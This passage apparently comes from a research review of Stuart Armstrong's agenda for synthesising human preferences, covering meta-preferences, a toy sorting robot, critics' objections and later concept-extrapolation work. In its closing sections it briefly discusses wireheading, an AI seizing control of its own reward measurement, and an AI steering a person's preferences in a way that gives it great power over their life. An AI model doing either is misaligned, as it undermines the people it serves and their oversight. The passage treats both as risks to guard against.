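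*Resolving human values completely and adequately* handles values that endorse or oppose each other in a circle by ignoring any effect a value has on its own weight and averaging the results over every order in which the values can be applied. Suppose a person distrusts their gut feelings about what to value, with weight 5, and distrusts their theories about it, with weight 3, and each attitude fully opposes the other. If the first attitude is applied first, it keeps its weight of 5 and reduces the second to zero. If the second is applied first, it keeps its weight of 3 and reduces the first to 2. The average weights are 3.5 and 1.5. This method always gives an answer, though Armstrong says the mathematics contains no real insight. A reader suggested arranging the values in levels instead, with each level affecting only the weights in the one below, but noted that the result might alternate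 forever as the number of levels grows.

The order in which meta-preferences are applied can matter even when they don't form a circle. Suppose "only the bins should matter" had a weight of 1. If it were applied first, it would reduce the weight of floor over belt to 1 for rubes, and the symmetry adjustment would then give that preference a weight of 0.5 for both kinds of object. If symmetry were applied first, both weights would be 1, and "only the bins should matter" would then reduce them to 0. Both meta-preferences concern the same kind of preference, so ranking them by level doesn't determine which comes first.

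One of Armstrong's examples of self-reference is the desire not to be told what to do. Many people would reject any account of their values simply because a machine gave it to them. He is unsure how to solve this problem or how serious it is. He thinks the machine can ignore the objection if people object equally to every answer, and can weigh it against their other values if they object to some answers more than others.

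### Whether to trust people's meta-preferences

In a critique of the agenda, Steiner had raised the more basic problem that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. He accepted that Armstrong's scheme has to use such statements, because it collects people's answers in separate fragments and has no overall model of the person to keep them consistent. But the scheme then depends on people judging well how to combine the fragments, and Steiner thinks they don't. No reply from Armstrong appears in the discussion under the critique. Armstrong's rules provide some protection, since a weak meta-preference can't override a strong ordinary preference, but they provide little against a bad principle that someone holds strongly.

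Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. He would worry less if the method were used on someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Armstrong replied that in the bad cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences, and that he was working on how to avoid meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant. The robot's mistaken forecast comes from ignorance, so better information fixes it. But if a person has all the facts and still wants to be more cruel, the designer would have to judge that wish in order to give it less weight, and meta-preferences were meant to reduce the need for such judgments.

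Dai also doubted the method would be simple even for MacAskill, because if MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, the machine may have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong said the machine could in principle run a simulation of MacAskill until he was satisfied. He thought the machine would more likely produce something MacAskill found understandable but rather ad hoc, and Armstrong considered that adequate.

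### Ranking Star Wars films

In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried a version of the process on himself by ranking the main Star Wars films. He was sure from the start that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. Most of the order didn't exist until he worked it out, and he thought a different mood would have produced a substantially different one. *Rogue One* would have moved up if he had given more weight to an exciting story, and down if he had given more to the characters' emotional development.

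He compared pairs of films on whatever features seemed relevant, then removed the circular preferences. *A New Hope* and *The Rise of Skywalker* ended up equal, mainly because he had placed both relative to the other films and couldn't compare them with each other. The equals sign between them doesn't mean he judged them equally good.

Armstrong identified three possible meta-preferences in what he had done. He wanted to avoid circular preferences, he preferred criteria he could defend in public, and he wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The second made a difference because he really liked *The Rise of Skywalker* but felt unable to justify putting it above *A New Hope*. He could not satisfy the third, because *Revenge of the Sith* lost every direct comparison with the films outside its own trilogy.

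Armstrong was not convinced that all three were genuine synthesis meta-preferences. The second had been more subconscious, and the third looked like an ordinary preference. He wrote that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement. The third also conflicts with his rule that synthesis meta-preferences may change how the procedure works but may not dictate its result. The second raises a practical problem, because a machine that questioned him in private might get a different ranking from one that published his answers.

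Gordon Seidoh Worley, another writer on AI alignment, doubted in the comments that people have meta-preferences that behave systematically. He thought there might be only statistical regularities in the momentary preferences people have when making decisions. Armstrong asked how he would classify "I want to be a more generous person" or "I want to want to write". Worley called them statistical regularities over statistical regularities over preferences. On that view, a machine could still estimate these regularities, but the weight it found would depend on which decisions it sampled, and subtracting that weight from another preference would need a separate justification.

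## Unfamiliar objects and the step from robot to human

Towards the end of *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong adds purple cubes and purple eggs to a belt that had carried only rubes and bleggs. The robot's utility is αV_r + βV_b. V_r is 1 for each correctly sorted rube and −1 for each wrongly sorted one, V_b is the equivalent for bleggs, and α and β are 10.46 and 8.60 if the first calculation stands. Purple cubes resemble rubes more than bleggs but don't count as either, so the formula doesn't define a value for them.

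Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend the formula:

- Ignore purple objects. This needs a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube. An object just inside the boundary would be worth 10.46 and one just outside it nothing.
- Scale the reward. A cube that counts as 60% rube would earn 60% of 10.46, or 6.28.
- Use the two spare bins, one for purple cubes and the other for purple eggs. The four bins then run from rube to blegg, and the robot puts each object where it fits best.

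He says the choice depends on how machine learning extrapolates concepts, on the designer's defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. The robot's two meta-preferences don't help with it, because all three rules involve only the bins and can treat cubes and eggs alike. The third rule also needs a value for the spare bins, which the robot has never compared with anything.

The robot then encounters a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty faces whose colour is halfway between red and blue. It is fairly round, like an egg, but has flat faces and sharp edges, like a cube. The robot's idea of a rube depends most on colour, which doesn't help here, and next on sharp edges, which Armstrong suggests may be because it has sensitive fingers. It therefore treats the icosahedron as closer to a rube. Another robot might rely more on roundness and treat it as closer to a blegg. The two robots could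 give identical answers to every question about rubes and bleggs and still disagree about the icosahedron.

### The button

Finally, the belt fills with objects that look nothing like rubes or bleggs. Some change shape, some are alive, and some float in the air. The robot can press a button to stop them, though this won't bring any more rubes or bleggs. If the robot's utility comes only from the bins, it gains nothing by pressing the button, because ignoring the strange objects doesn't reduce its utility.

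The button can have value if the robot has kept its belt values, under which a rube leaving the room costs 4.44 and a blegg leaving costs 2. Suppose an object is a parts rube and b parts blegg. These need not add up to 1, since a rube glued to a blegg is fully both. Letting the object leave might cost 4.44a + 2b, and putting it in the wrong bin might cost αb or βa. Armstrong assumes that the robot is cautious and gives possible losses more importance than possible gains in ambiguous cases. Avoiding the object is then worth up to

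min{4.44a + 2b, αb, βa}.

For an object that is half rube and half blegg, the three losses are 3.22, 5.23 and 4.30, so pressing the button is worth up to 3.22.

Armstrong seems to have swapped two letters in this formula. Since α is the value of a rube, the rube part of an object in the blegg bin should reduce the utility by αa, and the blegg part of an object in the rube bin should reduce it by βb. The swap makes no difference to the half-and-half object.

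The result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is cautious. A robot that counted gains as well as losses would put the half-and-half object in the rube bin, gaining 5.23 for one half and losing 4.30 for the other. With a net gain of 0.93, it would have no reason to press the button.

The result also depends on the belt values, which the robot's own meta-preference has already removed, so the finished robot would ignore the button. Armstrong's agenda for humans adds a designer's rule for caution that the robot's calculation does not include. The rule gives ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value and reduces the weight of preferences about them, even if the person feels certain.

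### Grounding a person's concepts

Apart from these last few cases, the robot's concepts are already grounded, but people's concepts often aren't. Armstrong moved the problem of extending a wish for positive conscious experiences from the generalising step to the grounding step, where it is just as hard.

Researchers can apply Armstrong's prediction test to a supposed "hunger" signal by checking when the person last ate, but they have no agreed way to measure whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious. The web of connotations is also hard to apply, because consciousness ordinarily comes with a brain, speech and flinching from pain, while a machine might have the speech without the brain. The robot in his model would go by whichever connotation was strongest. That does no harm when the object is an icosahedron, but it is a poor way to decide which machines can suffer. The reader who had raised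 the problem suggested that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that an AI might learn to do the same if researchers understood the process better.

Everyday concepts look much easier for an AI to learn than they did when Armstrong wrote the agenda. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they prefer. A language model can easily list what "natural" suggests to people, which is the kind of information a web of connotations needs. But it learns this from how people use the word, and people have no settled usage for many of the cases that worry Armstrong. A commenter on *Value generalisation 2* also points out that an AI's capabilities can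 generalise to new situations without its values doing so.

### Errors people don't know they make

Rohin Shah, who summarised the toy model for his *Alignment Newsletter*, called it a nice illustration of a very abstract algorithm and said he would love more people to illustrate their algorithms this way. His comment did not address whether the method would work on people.

Another reader did address this, objecting that the model relies on something like survey answers. People may struggle to rate things of very different value on a consistent scale, and may not realise it. For example, someone might rate losing their phone at 5 and losing their home at 50, although they would give up a thousand phones to keep the home. If the ratings add up, the synthesised function would rank losing eleven phones as worse than losing the home.

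The robot's rule of subtracting the standard deviation wouldn't catch this error, because it is the same in every answer and so produces no variation. A meta-preference is unlikely to help either if the person doesn't know about the bias. The reader wanted a model of humans that learns about such errors from data other than survey answers. Behaviour is the obvious source, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a machine could interpret it only with further assumptions.

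Armstrong thinks combining preferences is fairly doable and identifying them is the tricky part. In *Toy model piece #1*, he says the best way to represent people's mental models is an empirical question that requires looking at how people think.

### The number of questions

A few comparisons cover all of the robot's preferences about rubes, but Armstrong expects a human's synthesis to involve millions of partial preferences, most of which the person has never been asked about.

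Experiments on language models give some idea of the work involved. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or $5,000. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to choose one, asking each question ten times in each order. By default, their method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, which requires about 180,000 answers per model. A person answering every ten seconds would need about 500 hours to give that many.

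The researchers then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that x will win 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, the figure is 64%. Unlike Armstrong's single weight, this separates how much better an outcome is from how consistently the model prefers it.

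The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a baseline that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

Language models could now replace Armstrong's invented robot, since they can answer all the questions his method needs. The largest models may be too consistent to test how the method handles conflicting preferences, and smaller ones might be more useful for that. The experiment also required a choice every time, so a model could not answer that two outcomes were incomparable.

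High consistency in language models doesn't show that people are consistent, and it needs to be measured with care. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) opens with a warning from Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of language models' cultural alignment.

### Inferring values from other values

A machine could ask fewer questions if it could work out some of the answers itself. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen him react to a scorpion, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in his bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's likely concern for his own health.

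His formula makes the value of an outcome o depend on its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and Impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −50 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 to her, even if she has never been asked about it.

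This could help with the third step of Armstrong's agenda, in which machine learning extends preferences to new situations. Suppose the robot wants rubes in the rube bin because a machine behind it needs objects with sharp edges. Purple cubes and the icosahedron would then belong in the same bin. Armstrong's final utility function doesn't record such reasons. De Font-Reaulx argues that utility functions in general lose this information, which is one reason value-learning researchers have overlooked the method.

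The method works less well for things people value for their own sake. If someone wants positive conscious experiences to exist for no further reason, the machine still has to decide which systems are conscious. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do about values that depend on false beliefs, such as wanting to smoke because one thinks it is harmless. Armstrong's agenda would remove or qualify such preferences.

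### Hand-designed steps or a large learned model

Steiner's critique of the agenda drew on the history of image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features worked better. He liked Armstrong's outline more than most value-learning proposals, but still saw it as mainly a list of human-designed parts. He compared researchers to dam builders who didn't yet know enough about their materials to draw up plans.

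Armstrong didn't think a larger model would be enough by itself. Training a model only to predict people pushes it towards describing them in ever finer detail, whereas people express their values in broader terms. For example, a person who wants to stay "healthy" hasn't specified what each organ should do. The broad goal of health and a detailed description of organ function may lead to the same medical treatment today, but could lead to different answers about whether that person would accept becoming a cyborg.

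A commenter replied that any highly capable AI would have to generalise well, so general progress in machine learning might solve the problem. The AI could find every reasonable interpretation of a person's values, invent cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask the person about them.

Steiner answered that "generalising" covers several tasks. A program trained to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary might handle new examples of those numbers perfectly and still fail on 33. Learning from flawed human answers how to give better ones is another task. He also worried that the AI would end up asking people the hardest questions and treating their answers as strong evidence.

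The commenter asked whether Steiner would trust even a faithful digital copy of a benevolent person, arguing that without some trust in human judgment there would be no hope of building a safe AI. Steiner thought a copy of a good alignment researcher would probably just keep working on the alignment problem.

The success of language models with everyday concepts supports Steiner's preference for learning over hand design. But another reader pointed out that people might not accept a model of their preferences that they couldn't understand. Armstrong's separate steps have an advantage here, because a person could see which preferences were outweighed and why.

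### Armstrong's odds

In 2019 Armstrong estimated that his approach had a better than 10% chance of making a safe AI possible, and that there was a 95% chance some of its ideas would be very useful for other alignment methods. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large conceptual ones. He added that the researchers at the original Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

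The second figure is much higher because other methods could use the agenda's definitions without carrying out the whole synthesis. For example, researchers who rely on what people say they want have to allow for lies. Armstrong's definition of preferences explains why lies are a problem, and an AI with that explanation might recognise similar problems that the researchers hadn't foreseen.

Armstrong accepts that an AI could only very roughly approximate the full synthesis, but argues that even a rough version would avoid disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Humans can easily see that most people would reject total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. He finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise but a smart AI would miss.

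A reader objected that the synthesis procedure seemed separate from the AI that would use its result, so the AI's intelligence couldn't show that the procedure worked. Armstrong explained that he was assuming the ideal procedure was sound and asking how well an AI could approximate it. The reader then asked how to make an AI aim at the ideal result, and why anyone should trust the ideal procedure. For the first question, Armstrong suggested giving the AI grounded concepts, a definition of the goal and valid ways to approximate it. He said much of the agenda addressed the second, and agreed that both questions needed more research.

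Total loneliness is also an easy case because most people already have strong preferences against it. The argument gives less protection in cases like that of the humans bred to want slavery, where existing preferences may not apply and people may not recognise a failure.

### Armstrong's later work

In April 2021 Armstrong called his earlier process "somewhat messy and ad hoc" and proposed a simpler one in *A possible preference algorithm*. The new process still uses energy minimisation, but doesn't need a separate category for many meta-preferences. The AI's future reward function is part of the future world, so people can have ordinary preferences about it, and about their own future preferences.

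The simpler scheme relies on underdefined concepts, such as a person's future self. Armstrong leaves this problem to be solved by future work on "model splintering", his term for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. The purple cubes are a mild example of such a breakdown.

Armstrong considers a person with inconsistent preferences and a strong wish for consistency. The AI could keep the person out of situations where the inconsistency matters, while pushing them towards consistent preferences. This is like pressing the robot's button for them, and it gives the AI considerable power over the person's life and character. Armstrong liked the elegance of the scheme but was nervous that he had missed something big.

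By 2022 Armstrong was at the company Aligned AI, working on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly after it splinters. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he calls it the very centre of AI alignment. The company's benchmark uses images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the words and expressions no longer match, the program has to produce several candidate meanings for the original labels.

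Another experiment uses pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures using almost any curve in either digit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show which features can vary independently. Similarly, if red eggs and blue cubes appeared on the robot's belt, the robot could learn that colour and shape are separate features and form a candidate rule for each.

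Armstrong strongly believes, but has not proved, that this approach can help with symbol grounding. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that best fits its training is to make more such videos. But the goal of making actual people happy fits far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so it should be among the leading candidate goals. He thinks getting the right goal onto the list is harder than choosing it, and he sees asking a human to choose as a stopgap for current systems.

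When the choice is unclear, Armstrong suggests a cautious combination, such as adding the logarithms of the candidates' values. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that this doesn't work if two candidates are exact opposites. For example, under one candidate Filan might always want more money in his bank account, while under another he might want less once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length.

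Armstrong agreed that cautious combination was only a placeholder, but said that people's preferences show no sign of such reversals. He also appealed to his 2019 agenda. If asked, most people would say they don't want their values to reverse for no reason, and the AI could count that as a meta-preference. Or the programmer could write in a rule against it. Armstrong would do something similar for wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the measurement of its reward. He gives about 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough to exclude it, and says that adding one would be his own value judgment.
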